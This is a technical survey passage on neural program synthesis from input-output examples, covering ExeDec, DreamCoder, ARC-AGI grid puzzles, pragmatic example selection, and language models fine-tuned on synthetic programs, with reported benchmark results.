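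In one of these problems, 3/16/1997 becomes "date: 16 mo: 3 year: 1997". The output contains 18 constant characters, and each takes two steps, one to choose the character and one to add it to the output. About 36 steps of the program therefore repeat this simple pair. A network that writes the whole program at once must produce a sequence longer than any it was trained on, but the execution-guided network only has to predict the next character at each step.

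### New combinations of known parts

A program can be unfamiliar without being long. Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ExeDec*, tested several kinds of compositional generalization, the ability to solve tasks that combine known parts in new ways. They defined five tests and built a version of each for the RobustFill and DeepCoder languages. For DeepCoder, the tests were:

| Test | Programs in training | Programs in the test |
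|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | one to four lines | five lines |
| Mixed groups | functions from only one of two groups | functions from both groups |
| Switched order | the two groups in one order | the two groups in another order |
| New function | Scanl1 alone, or programs without it | Scanl1 combined with other functions |
| New parameter | Scanl1 with subtraction and minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication and maximum |

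All five are support shifts, because the test programs could not have occurred in training. A test task might still be solvable by a program of the training kind, so for DeepCoder the researchers listed all the short programs that solve each task and kept only the tasks whose shortest solutions were all of the test kind.

ExeDec divides each step between two networks. The subgoal network predicts the values that the next step should produce, and the synthesizer network writes a line of code to produce them. In one RobustFill task, "alan Turing1" becomes "1.TURING, Alan" and "8:grace, HoppeR&" becomes "8.HOPPER, Grace". The subgoal network first predicts "1" and "8", and the synthesizer network writes an expression that extracts them. ExeDec removes the numbers from the front of the desired outputs and continues with ".TURING, Alan" and ".HOPPER, Grace". In DeepCoder, where the desired output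 stays the same, ExeDec instead stores the result of each line as a new variable.

Shi and colleagues compared ExeDec with a transformer that writes the whole program and with a version that works step by step but predicts no subgoals, much as PCCoder does. They trained each system five times and used 1,000 test tasks for each kind of test. With a beam of ten, the average results were:

| | RobustFill, same distribution | RobustFill, five tests | DeepCoder, same distribution | DeepCoder, five tests |
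|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| Step by step, no subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |

Most of the improvement came from working step by step. The subgoals added five to seven points on the five tests, but they made results slightly worse on familiar DeepCoder tasks. ExeDec still failed more than three quarters of the DeepCoder tasks that needed new combinations. Steps depend on each other more in DeepCoder than in RobustFill. A RobustFill program joins independent pieces that appear separately in the output, while each line of a DeepCoder program can hide traces of the lines before it.

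The step-by-step systems also depend on search, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. When Shi and colleagues allowed only one attempt per task, the whole-program transformer scored 50.7% on familiar DeepCoder tasks, while ExeDec and the version without subgoals scored about 40%. With ten parallel attempts, the transformer gained only three points, while the other two gained more than 20.

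One failure shows how patterns from a data generator can persist despite execution guidance. The task was to compute running totals (Scanl1 with addition), take the first few, and sort them. Each training program used functions from only one group, but Scanl1 belongs to a different group from the other two functions. The system without subgoals chose Scanl1 correctly, then kept choosing functions from Scanl1's group until the program crashed. Yet it solved the rest of the task when the researchers gave it the running totals as if they were the original input. They suspect that the network detected from the variables that Scanl1 had produced the totals, and then followed the pattern in its training data.

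ExeDec solved the task. Its synthesizer network can't make this mistake in the same way, because it receives only the values before and after one step. The subgoal network could still learn the pattern, but only by working out which values a function from the same group could produce, which is harder than repeating the group.

The subgoal network is also the weaker of the two. Shi and colleagues measured how often each network got a single step right when all earlier steps were correct. On familiar DeepCoder tasks, the subgoal network predicted the exact values 55.8% of the time, while the synthesizer network, given the right values, wrote a working line 98.9% of the time. In the switched-order test, the figures fell to 16.4% and 77.8%. The subgoal figures are probably too low, because any other valid route to the solution counts as an error.

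### Subgoals that suit the synthesizer

ExeDec's subgoal network learns to copy the intermediate values of the generator's programs. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, questioned whether those are the best subgoals. In their example, a program turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive ones and doubling them. The correct first subgoal is [7, -1, 2, -2, -1]. A network might predict [7, 0, 2, 3, -1], which is right in three of five places, so its training penalty is small. But no function that changes each number separately can turn one 1 into 0 and the other into -1, so the synthesizer network gets an impossible task.

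Zenkner and colleagues trained a synthesizer network and froze it. They then trained the subgoal network with an additional reward that rose with the probability the frozen network gave to the correct line of code after receiving the subgoal. They compared this subgoal network with one that used the same synthesizer but learned only by copying.

| | Copied subgoals | Subgoals trained with the synthesizer |
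|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder tasks, same lengths as in training | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepCoder tasks, longer programs | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam tasks, same lengths | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Lambdabeam tasks, longer programs | 28.5% | 32.5% |
| RobustFill tasks, same lengths | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| RobustFill tasks, longer programs | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Lambdabeam extends DeepCoder's language with functions that the synthesizer builds itself. The new training helped in the two list languages, where a task can often be split in several ways. It made no difference in RobustFill, where the steps have to produce the pieces of the output in a fixed order. The researchers had predicted this result. They stress that the relative gain on DeepCoder is larger for longer programs. In percentage points, however, the gain is about the same (7.4 against 7.1), and on Lambdabeam it is smaller for longer programs.

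On familiar DeepCoder tasks, the new subgoals exactly matched the true intermediate values in 31.7% of steps, compared with 79.2% for the copied subgoals. But the synthesizer network wrote the correct line in 87.2% of steps with the new subgoals, compared with 73.0% with the copied ones. This means that in more than half of all steps with the new subgoals, it wrote the correct line despite receiving a wrong subgoal. The new subgoals had become hints that worked for this particular network, so the subgoal network needs retraining if the synthesizer changes.

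When given the true intermediate values from the generator's own programs, the synthesizer network solved 79.8% of the longer DeepCoder tasks, almost twice as many as with the best learned subgoals. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in choosing the next subgoal. On about 63 of 2,000 DeepCoder tasks, though, the system succeeded with learned subgoals and failed with the true values, nearly always by finding a different program from the generator's.

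Two smaller tests evaluated the new training on tasks from outside the generator and on a larger model. On 129 list problems that other researchers had designed to study how people learn rules, the new training raised the score from 33.0% to 42.3%, without retraining for those problems. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, solved 69 of 200 DeepCoder tasks after the new training and 61 after the same amount of ordinary training. This second result comes from one training run, and a difference of eight tasks could be due to chance.

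### A generator built from solved tasks

Execution guidance leaves the generator's biases in place, and a step-by-step network still learns them. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) changed the generator itself, using at most a few hundred tasks in each domain. It starts with a library of basic functions and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the wake phase, the system tries to solve the training tasks. It runs programs in order of the probability its network gives them and keeps up to five good solutions per task.

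In the abstraction phase, the system looks for code that the solutions share and adds it to the library as new functions. It chooses the functions that minimize the combined length of the library and the solutions. If ten solutions contain the same eight-symbol fragment, writing it out each time takes 80 symbols, while defining it once and calling it ten times takes 18. Shared code is often hidden because the solutions express it differently, so the system also searches through equivalent ways of writing each solution. It discovered "map", the function that applies an operation to each element of a list, from one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number.

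In the dreaming phase, the system trains its network on an equal mix of real tasks it has solved and "dreams", which are random programs drawn from the current library and run on inputs taken from the real tasks.

The generator samples programs from the library, so adding a function changes what it produces. Suppose the generator picks each of 20 functions equally often, and a useful fragment needs eight particular picks in a row. It then produces that fragment about once in 26 billion tries. Once the fragment is added as the 21st function, the generator picks it about once in 21 tries. The dreams come to resemble the solved tasks, but they also combine the functions in new ways. When DreamCoder learned to draw, its early dreams were mostly single line segments. After 20 rounds they included complex figures, although the published pictures are a selection of the most interesting ones.

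Taking the inputs from real tasks also keeps them from revealing the program. For each dream, DreamCoder searches for a solution, as it does during its wake phase, and trains its network to predict the best one it finds rather than the random program that generated the dream. The network therefore learns one standard way to write each function instead of splitting probability among equivalent programs.

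Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 109 list-processing tasks and tested it on another 109. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the maximum, used the maximum to find the nth largest number, and used that to sort. Its sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library and 32 with the original functions. For text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 tasks and was tested on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The competition's best system had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same allowance.

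Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with a RobustFill-style network trained on programs from the original library, which never changed. This comparison is the most relevant to random training data. They also tested versions of DreamCoder without the network or without new library functions. The full DreamCoder solved the most test tasks in every domain. In drawing and in building towers from blocks, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative passed 60%.

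The results don't show that the method adapts to what users want, because the 128 text-editing tasks for training were automatically generated, and in most domains the researchers made the training and test tasks by splitting one collection in half. The generator moves only towards the practice tasks that the system solves, and a kind of task that it never solves adds nothing to the library. The loop therefore needs some tasks that are easy enough to solve at the start. It can also take a lot of computing. When Ellis and colleagues began with little more than recursion and a few list operations from 1959, DreamCoder needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. Other researchers have since used wake-sleep learning to adapt language models.

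### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, is a popular test of whether a system can recombine what it knows. Each puzzle typically shows three to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 cells on each side and ten possible colours. Competitions use hidden puzzles that are meant to differ from all the published ones. When *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared several ways of solving such puzzles, the best AI systems scored no more than 29% on the newer version, ARC-AGI-2. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date.

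Ouellette wanted to know exactly what each system had seen in training, so the experiment used 14 training tasks and 7 test tasks. The training tasks flip a grid, move its contents by one cell, colour them green, or do two of these in a row. All but one of the test tasks use the same operations in new combinations. The other moves everything to the left, a direction missing from the training tasks, but a system could solve it by flipping the grid, moving its contents to the right and flipping it back. Each system attempted ten puzzles of each test task, with three minutes per puzzle.

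Ouellette's execution-guided synthesizer, GridCoder 2, uses a small transformer trained from scratch on 200,000 examples. The transformer writes a program one instruction at a time and receives the result of each one. A search then tries the most probable programs first.

The main competitor was test-time fine-tuning, which continues to train a network on the example pairs of the puzzle it has to solve. The network then outputs the answer grid directly, without writing a program. Ouellette used the method that came second in the 2024 ARC competition, but discarded what its half-billion-parameter language model had learned from text and retrained it on the 14 tasks. A separate experiment used the model with its text training intact and added the competition method's extra training data, which include flipped and rotated copies of the training puzzles.

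| Test task | GridCoder 2 | GridCoder 2 without search | Fine-tuning, model from scratch | Fine-tuning, original model and extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, colour green | 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Flip sideways, move right | 80% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Move diagonally | 100% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 100% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Flip sideways, move right, flip vertically | 70% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
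| Colour green, move diagonally | 60% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Move left | 50% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Among the systems trained only on the 14 tasks, guided synthesis performed far better than the others. The same network without the search did no better than fine-tuning, so it had learned enough to guide a search but not enough to pick the right program on the first attempt. GridCoder 1, an earlier system that searches without running partial programs, averaged 43%. The gap between it and guided synthesis can't be attributed to execution guidance alone, because GridCoder 1 also used a different programming language.

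Fine-tuning the original model gave the highest average. Without fine-tuning, that model solved 50%, and fine-tuning with the extra data but no pretraining solved 36%. Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. The extra data support this for some tasks, because a flipped copy of "move right" is the task "move left". With those copies in the training data, the model without pretraining solved 90% of the "move left" puzzles, up from zero, but the task was no longer unfamiliar. For the pretrained model, nobody can check whether the text it learned from contained similar operations, so the 90% could reflect either recall or recombination.

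The comparison also favours GridCoder 2 because Ouellette designed its programming language, so the instructions needed for the test tasks were available from the start, while the fine-tuned network had to learn to produce the grids cell by cell. The experiment is small too, with only seven test tasks built from a handful of operations. In a further test on real ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, Ouellette added 11 instructions and six training tasks, but the language could still express solutions to at most 18 puzzles, largely because it had no way to detect objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those, or 1.5% of the whole set.

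Ouellette also reports some surprising solutions. In one puzzle, which required flipping the grid and moving its contents to the right, GridCoder 2 left out the instructions that clear the leftmost column. Ouellette counts this as a more efficient program, since that column was already empty. But if the column had something in it, the shorter program would not give the intended result. This is another case of program aliasing that the held-out grid didn't reveal.

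## Examples that people choose, compared with random ones (2020-2026)

The generators described so far draw inputs at random, or pick them to exercise a program in varied ways or to make a synthesizer fail. People pick examples that they expect to make their meaning clear, so their choices carry information. Suppose a user wants a regular expression (regex), a pattern that describes a set of strings, and shows that it should match the string ab. The pattern "ab" fits, and so does "ab with an optional c at the end". Someone who wanted the optional c would probably have shown abc, so the plain pattern is the better guess. Training on randomly drawn examples doesn't reward a network for making this inference, because no one chose those examples to make a meaning clear.

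In the formula for the optimal network, G(X | P) is the probability that the generator draws inputs X for program P. For real users, it should be the probability that a person who wants P would show X. Sampling more evenly doesn't ensure this, because a generator can cover every kind of input and still get this probability wrong.

### A speaker and two listeners

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, estimated this factor without user data. They used a model from linguistics called Rational Speech Acts, which treats the user as a speaker and the synthesizer as a listener.

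Call the pattern with the optional c program A and the plain pattern program B. Example e1 is "ab matches" and example e2 is "abc matches". A fits both examples, and B fits only e1. The calculation has three steps:

1. The literal listener gives every consistent program the same probability. Given e1, it gives A and B 50% each. Given e2, it gives A 100%.
2. The pragmatic speaker, a model of the user, picks each example in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the right program. For A, these probabilities are 1/2 for e1 and 1 for e2, so the speaker shows e1 a third of the time and e2 two thirds of the time. For B, the speaker always shows e1.
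3. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. Given e1, A has a weight of 1/3 and B has a weight of 1, so A gets 25% and B gets 75%.

The result depends on which examples the user can give. If the user can also show strings that must not match, "abc doesn't match" identifies B. The speaker then shows e1 a third of the time for either program, and the pragmatic listener again assigns each program 50%. The same happens with any two programs that return exactly one output for each input, as most list and string programs do.

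With more programs, the pragmatic listener again prefers some to others, because some examples rule out more programs than others. In a small game that Pu and colleagues worked through by hand, a hidden line covers one or more neighbouring cells in a row of four, and each example reveals whether one cell is covered. The user reveals that the second cell is covered, then that the third is. Four lines fit, so the literal listener gives each 25%. The pragmatic listener gives 31% to the line that covers exactly those two cells, 28% to cells one to three, 21% to cells two to four and 19% to all four. The two three-cell lines are mirror images, but their probabilities differ because the model's speaker picks examples one at a time, so the order of the examples matters.

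### Tests with people

For their user study, Pu and colleagues built a small language that can draw 17,976 different patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a 7×7 grid of pebbles. An example is one symbol in one cell, so there are 343 possible examples. Each of 48 people recruited online tried to get two "robots" to reproduce ten patterns, placing one symbol at a time and seeing the robot's guess after each. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one.

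People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. With the literal robot, they had to place pebbles around a pattern to show where it ended, while the pragmatic robot could often infer the pattern's size from its corners.

In a simulation where the pragmatic speaker took the user's place, a handwritten preference for patterns with few symbols did almost as well as the pragmatic listener, needing 3.8 symbols on average compared with 3.34. The test favoured the pragmatic listener, because the simulated user behaved exactly as that listener assumes.

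Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, tested 30 people on 350 regexes for strings of 0s and 1s. Half could show only strings that match, and they succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic synthesizer and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half could also show strings that don't match, and the success rates were nearly equal (98% against 97%), as the two-program calculation would suggest. The pragmatic synthesizer still needed fewer examples, a median of two per task against five. The literal synthesizer was a weak baseline, though, because it picked at random among the regexes that fit. The researchers couldn't use the common rule of returning the shortest program, since the shortest regex matches every string.

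### Training on examples that a speaker model chose

Both studies calculated the probabilities exactly, which is slow. A direct calculation compares every program with every other program on every possible example. For the grid language, that is about 111 billion steps for a single example. Pu and colleagues reduced the work by skipping combinations that don't fit and storing intermediate results. Their method still has to list every program, which makes it impractical for data-cleaning languages.

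*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) moved the calculation into the generation of training data. Its method, PRAX, trains a speaker network to generate an example from a regex and a listener network to generate a regex from examples. Both first train on random examples for 100,000 regexes.

To make a better training item, the speaker network proposes several examples for a target regex, and the listener network proposes other regexes that fit the examples chosen so far. The computer checks which regexes fit which examples, runs the speaker calculation on this small table, and keeps the example that best identifies the target. It repeats this to build a set of up to ten examples. Each round covers 1,024 regexes, and then both networks train on the new data. This makes G(X | P) resemble a helpful user's choices, so training pushes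 the listener network towards the pragmatic listener. The listener network then needs no speaker calculation when someone uses it.

In the user study, 11 computer science students described 340 regexes to three synthesizers. They gave up to ten examples for each regex, one at a time, and saw the synthesizer's best guess after each example. The researchers also gave the recorded examples to GPT-3.5, a general language model.

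| Synthesizer | Extra training after the random examples | Solved within ten examples | Average over turns one to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | none | 43.4% | 23.3% |
| Human-trained | examples that people wrote for 400 regexes | 58.7% | 34.9% |
| PRAX | generated examples for 5,120 regexes | 66.1% | 37.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not applicable | 7.4% | 4.8% |

The standard errors are four to five points, so PRAX's lead of almost 23 points over the literal network is far larger than chance would produce. Its lead over the human-trained network could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because users had chosen their examples in response to other systems' guesses.

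In one task, the target was a 4 followed by at least two As, and the user's only example was a 4 followed by a long row of As. The literal network guessed "a 4 followed by one or more As", but the training led PRAX to guess the target. The researchers explain that someone who wanted to allow 4A would have given it as an example.

The study doesn't show that generated examples are as good as human ones in general. PRAX trained on almost 13 times as many regexes as the human-trained network, although a network trained on only 400 generated sets also did well on the recorded examples. The human-trained network learned from 400 sets that people wrote for another person without seeing any guesses, while the test users saw a guess after every example. The researchers also used human data for PRAX, choosing its best training round with 40 human-written sets.

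The "literal" network was not strictly literal either, because about half of its random examples were strings drawn from the target regex. In the earlier case, program A would produce ab about half the time and B every time, so a network at the training optimum would already favor B over A by two to one. The study therefore compares a network trained on chosen examples with one trained on random examples, not with one that ignores where its examples came from.

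The researchers also drew the test regexes from the same sampler as the training regexes and assigned them to participants. The study therefore measures how well participants can communicate a given program, but not whether the sampler's programs are the ones people want.

### One ranking for all examples

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) presented another way to avoid the slow calculation. The researchers ran the exact method on simulated conversations between a speaker and a listener, then fitted a single ranking of all programs to the results. In use, a fast synthesizer finds the programs that fit the user's examples, and the ranking sorts them. This was more than 100 times faster than the exact method.

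They proved that when the user gives only one example, a fixed ranking reproduces the pragmatic listener's order. The pragmatic listener's probability for a consistent program is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the example and one that depends only on the program. The first is the same for every candidate, so the second decides the order. The second number is 2/3 for A and 2 for B. A generator that drew B three times as often as A, and drew its strings without regard to the program, would therefore teach a network the same 25% and 75%. So for single examples, the information in a user's choice has the same effect as a different prior over programs. With several examples, the order of two programs can depend on which examples the user gives, and no fixed ranking can capture that.

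In a test with eight people and a space of 3,500 regexes, users succeeded 93.75% of the time with the ranking and 65.63% with a literal synthesizer. The researchers also replayed examples from the two earlier user studies, using two ways of fitting the ranking. On examples that people had given to the pragmatic synthesizers, the success rates were:

| Synthesizer | Grid patterns | Regexes |
|---|---|---|
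| Literal | 15.46% | 13.33% |
| Ranking fitted by swapping pairs of programs | 49.82% | 68.33% |
| Ranking fitted by a neural network | 86.94% | 28.33% |
| Exact pragmatic listener | 91.75% | 81.67% |

Neither way of fitting the ranking came close to the exact method in both languages.

### Asking the user

A synthesizer can also choose the inputs itself and ask the user for the outputs. *FlashProfile* (2017) notes that users typically fill in only the first few rows of a dataset. Its method groups the inputs by format and asks about one from each group, so FlashFill needs fewer examples. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) found that a synthesizer that compared a more varied sample of programs missed fewer necessary questions but could ask unnecessary ones.

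*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* applies this approach to Python. The system samples about a hundred programs from a language model, runs them on a fixed set of inputs, and groups those that give the same outputs. It then requests the desired output for the input expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and discards every group that gave a different output. When one group holds more than half of the probability, the system stops and returns a program from that group.

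If each answer is certain to give at least one bit of information, and the right group starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the system needs at most ten questions. This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but the system only has estimates from its samples. The system also returns the right group only if no group with a higher starting probability remains after the questions.

The stopping rule makes a bad prior especially harmful. In the earlier example with HEAD and MAXIMUM, the network gave HEAD a probability of 90%, so this system would return HEAD immediately. One question about [2, 7] would have shown which program the user wanted. In the experiments, 34% to 63% of runs, depending on the model, ended with a wrong program.

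Six small language models were tested on *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark with 1,114 hidden Python functions that a system can run on inputs of its choice. The benchmark's own method lets the language model choose the inputs and when to stop. With ten starting examples, the new method raised the accuracy of Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2%, and that of the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 29.9% to 41.5%. Ministral-8B did worse with the new method (22.6% against 26.4%). Picking the most informative input reduced the number of inputs tried, but its accuracy was within noise of the best alternative selection method. The new method also made 32 to 78 model calls per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the benchmark's method.

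When the system picks the input, the user's choice of example carries no information, so it is correct to read the answer literally. But the method also reads the starting examples literally. This does no harm in the benchmark, where no user picked them to make a point, but with a real user it would discard what the choice implies. The benchmark's hidden function also answers every question correctly, while people may make mistakes.

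### Users who don't choose helpfully

The pragmatic listener assumes that users choose their examples well, but some users give none. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) also let users describe a program in other ways, and on some tasks up to a third of those unfamiliar with the programming language gave no examples. If people fill in the first rows of a spreadsheet, the order of the data determines which inputs they use.

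In that case, the pragmatic listener can do worse than the literal one. Suppose 70% of users want program A from the earlier case and 30% want B, and both listeners use these shares as priors. If every user shows e1 because ab is in the first row, the literal listener returns A and is right 70% of the time. The pragmatic listener multiplies A's 0.7 by 1/3 and B's 0.3 by 1, returns B, and is right 30% of the time. If users instead choose as the speaker model predicts, B is the better answer, but it is right for only 56% of those who show e1.

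*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves a general result about this risk for a robot that learns a goal from a person's behaviour. The person either simply pursues the goal or tries to teach it, and the robot assumes one or the other. A robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is. The proof compares both cases with a third, in which the person isn't teaching and the robot correctly assumes so. The first robot does at least as well as this one because teaching can only help a robot that doesn't expect it, and the second does no better because wrongly assuming that the person is teaching can only hurt.

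They then used recorded data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which some tile colours cost points. Half of them knew that another person would learn from their route. The robot that assumed people were teaching did no better than the literal robot, even on the routes of people who were trying to teach. The teaching model fit only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. This explains only part of the result, because in a simulation with the same mixture of people, the teaching robot still reached 90% accuracy and beat the literal robot.

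This seems to conflict with the program studies, where people did better with pragmatic synthesizers, but the tasks and the feedback differed. The grid-pattern and regex users saw a guess after every example and could adjust the next one. The people in the tile experiment were teaching another person and never saw what the robot had inferred.

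## Language models trained on synthetic programs (2024-2026)

The generators described so far draw programs from a grammar, which specifies which programs are possible but not which ones people are likely to want. A language model pretrained on human code has learned something about what people want. For example, it gives a program that puts the surname first a far higher probability than a random chain of string functions. The model can be the synthesizer, with a prior over programs before training on any synthetic data. It can also be the generator, writing the training programs and their inputs.

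In 2024, Li and Ellis found that pretrained language models did poorly when given only examples and no description of the task in words. Fine-tuning a model (continuing its training) on synthetic problems raised its scores sharply, and several later projects use much the same method.

### A model writes the programs and the inputs

Li and Ellis worked on functions for lists of integers, text editing, and drawing in LOGO, a language whose programs move a pen across a page. They started with 50 solved problems for lists, 40 for text and 200 for drawings. They put several of these problems, called seeds, into each prompt and asked DeepSeekCoder-33B, an open code model, to write more like them. For lists, the model wrote a Python function and then ten inputs for it. For text, it wrote a small table of data and then a function to transform it.

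As before, the outputs came from running each function, so the labels are correct even when the model is wrong about what its own function does. This produced 10,000 list problems, 10,000 text problems and 32,000 drawing problems. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder models with 7 and 33 billion parameters to write a program from its examples. A drawing problem has one output and no input, and the model receives the picture as a 32×32 grid of digits, each showing how much ink its square contains.

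The training objective is the same as before, so the best possible network still gives each consistent program a probability proportional to G(P) × G(X | P). The seeds and the language model now define both factors. This removes the need to calculate safe ranges, and the inputs look more like what people type. But the model still writes inputs to suit a particular function, so the inputs can reveal the function.

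### The scores in 2024

The text-editing test used problems from PROSE, a public Microsoft collection. The last column of the table shows the number of problems where at least one candidate was right.

| System | Generalization accuracy | A right program among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| FlashFill in Excel | 33% | not reported |
| FlashFill++, a 2023 symbolic successor | not reported | about 100% |
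| Fine-tuned model, 33 billion parameters | 82% | 88% |

The language model's lead over FlashFill, 82% to 33%, is less impressive than it looks. FlashFill scored 92% in the RobustFill study, on tasks its developers had used to build it, so its score depends heavily on which tasks are tested. The fine-tuned model scores about 12 points below the newer symbolic system on the only measure reported for both.

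The model solved more of the 77 test problems on lists than GPT-4 or the best symbolic search from an earlier study. It also solved 90% of the drawing problems, more than DreamCoder, whose researchers had introduced the original version of those problems. Writing general-purpose Python let the model solve tasks that FlashFill-style languages can't express. For example, to turn NY into New York and CA into California, it wrote a program containing a dictionary of state names.

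The model's first guess was almost never right. It needed tens or hundreds of samples per problem, which took a few minutes on a graphics card. As with RobustFill, much of the success came from running and checking the candidate programs. Li and Ellis suggest that a language model's tendency to produce many doubtful possibilities may even help here, because a wrong guess wastes only a little computing time.

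### What makes a problem hard for the model

A search that lists programs in order of length takes longer to find long programs. To find out which programs take a language model longer to find, Li and Ellis compared the average computing budget that each problem needed with three quantities. The first was the size of the program. The second was its description length under the prior, which is −log of the probability that the generator would write it. The third was its description length under the fine-tuned model, −log q(P | X, Y), which takes the examples into account.

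The third predicted the budget best, and the other two did poorly. If the model were only imitating its training programs and ignoring the examples, the second should have done as well as the third. This is good evidence that the model uses the examples.

The third quantity explains less about why some problems are hard. If one sample is right with probability q, the model needs 1/q samples on average, and the logarithm of 1/q is −log q. This quantity is therefore nearly the logarithm of the sampling budget it predicts, differing only because several programs can solve a problem. Li and Ellis acknowledge that their finding leaves open why the model gives some correct programs so little probability.

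### Seeds from an easier collection

Li and Ellis tested the model away from its training data by changing the seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of other PROSE problems when the seeds came from PROSE, but 59% when they came from SyGuS, an easier collection of text-editing problems from program synthesis competitions. The test language and the pretrained model were the same, so the 17-point drop comes from the seeds and the problems that the generator made from them. Accuracy also fell when the researchers tested a list model on problems with unusual functions, and when they tested a drawing model, trained from programs of up to 12 lines, on longer ones.

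They then tried to close the gap with problems from the new collection that came without solutions, much as a company might have its users' examples but not the programs those users wanted. The model attempts these problems, and the researchers add any solutions it finds to the seeds. The generator writes new training problems from the enlarged set, the researchers fine-tune the model again, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of wake-sleep learning.

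The loop added around ten percentage points or more in every domain. For text and lists, this was a relative gain of about 16%, which would raise 59% to roughly 68%, still below the 76% from matching seeds. On the long drawing programs, the number of solved problems roughly tripled, but the test had only 31 problems, so ten points is about three problems. Because many text problems came with few examples, the researchers also used the held-out examples to decide which problems the model had solved. A real system would instead need its users to confirm that a program works.

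The loop mostly helped with problems that resembled ones the model could already solve occasionally. The model never solved drawings unlike those, although one fine-tuned on the right kind of data could. DreamCoder has the same limit. Li and Ellis suggest adding problems of intermediate difficulty to help the model progress to harder ones.

### Grid puzzles grown from 160 programs

ARC's grid puzzles are harder for this recipe because random grids are useless as inputs for most of them. For example, a puzzle about extending a line until it hits an obstacle needs grids that contain lines and obstacles. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, solved this by including a function in each seed program that generates suitable grids at random. They wrote 100 of these seeds by hand in Python, each for one ARC training puzzle. Each seed also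 has a description in words and a function that transforms a grid.

A language model then combined and altered the descriptions to create descriptions of new puzzles. For each one, the system looked up seeds with similar descriptions and showed them to a model, which wrote the two functions. Running them produced the examples. The researchers later wrote 60 more seeds to cover training puzzles that their models still got wrong. In total, they generated 400,000 synthetic problems.

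They used the data to fine-tune two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. One copy learned to write a program, which the researchers call induction, and the other learned to output the answer grid directly, which they call transduction. The combined system tries induction first and uses the direct answer only if none of the sampled programs fits the examples. The table shows the share of 400 validation puzzles solved within two tries, after training on 100,000 synthetic problems.

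| Who wrote the synthetic puzzles | Writes a program (2,048 samples) | Predicts the grid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions and code | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 wrote descriptions, GPT-4o-mini wrote code | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

Better descriptions raised the program writer's score by almost eight points and the direct predictor's by less than two. The two models also solved largely different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction worked better on puzzles that depend on vaguer visual impressions. Li and colleagues found the same division when they trained many copies from different random starting points. In the RobustFill study, writing programs had been clearly better, but every task there was a text edit that a short program could express.

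Adding synthetic puzzles kept improving the results, but adding seeds soon stopped helping. The researchers conjecture that each seed introduces a few concepts and that 100 seeds cover nearly all the important ones. If so, this may be due as much to ARC as to the method. The seeds are solutions to the benchmark's own training puzzles, so they reflect the kind of puzzle its designers make. Seeds from another source might not have covered the validation puzzles so well.

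Competition results from the time show how far the recipe spread. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, says that the best single entries of either kind scored around 40% and that every top score came from combining the two. The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the winning entry, NVARC, scored 24.0% and trained on synthetic puzzles made by mixing concepts. The survey gives the number of puzzles as 103,000 in one place and 266,000 in another.

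### Choosing among the programs that fit

A language model's prior reduces program aliasing but doesn't remove it. In the text-editing test, the model had a correct program among its candidates for 88% of the problems but returned a correct one for only 82%, because it picked at random among the programs that fit the examples. On ARC, about 9% of the sampled programs that fit the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About half of these wrong programs came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were correct, so a majority vote would have given the right answer on those puzzles.

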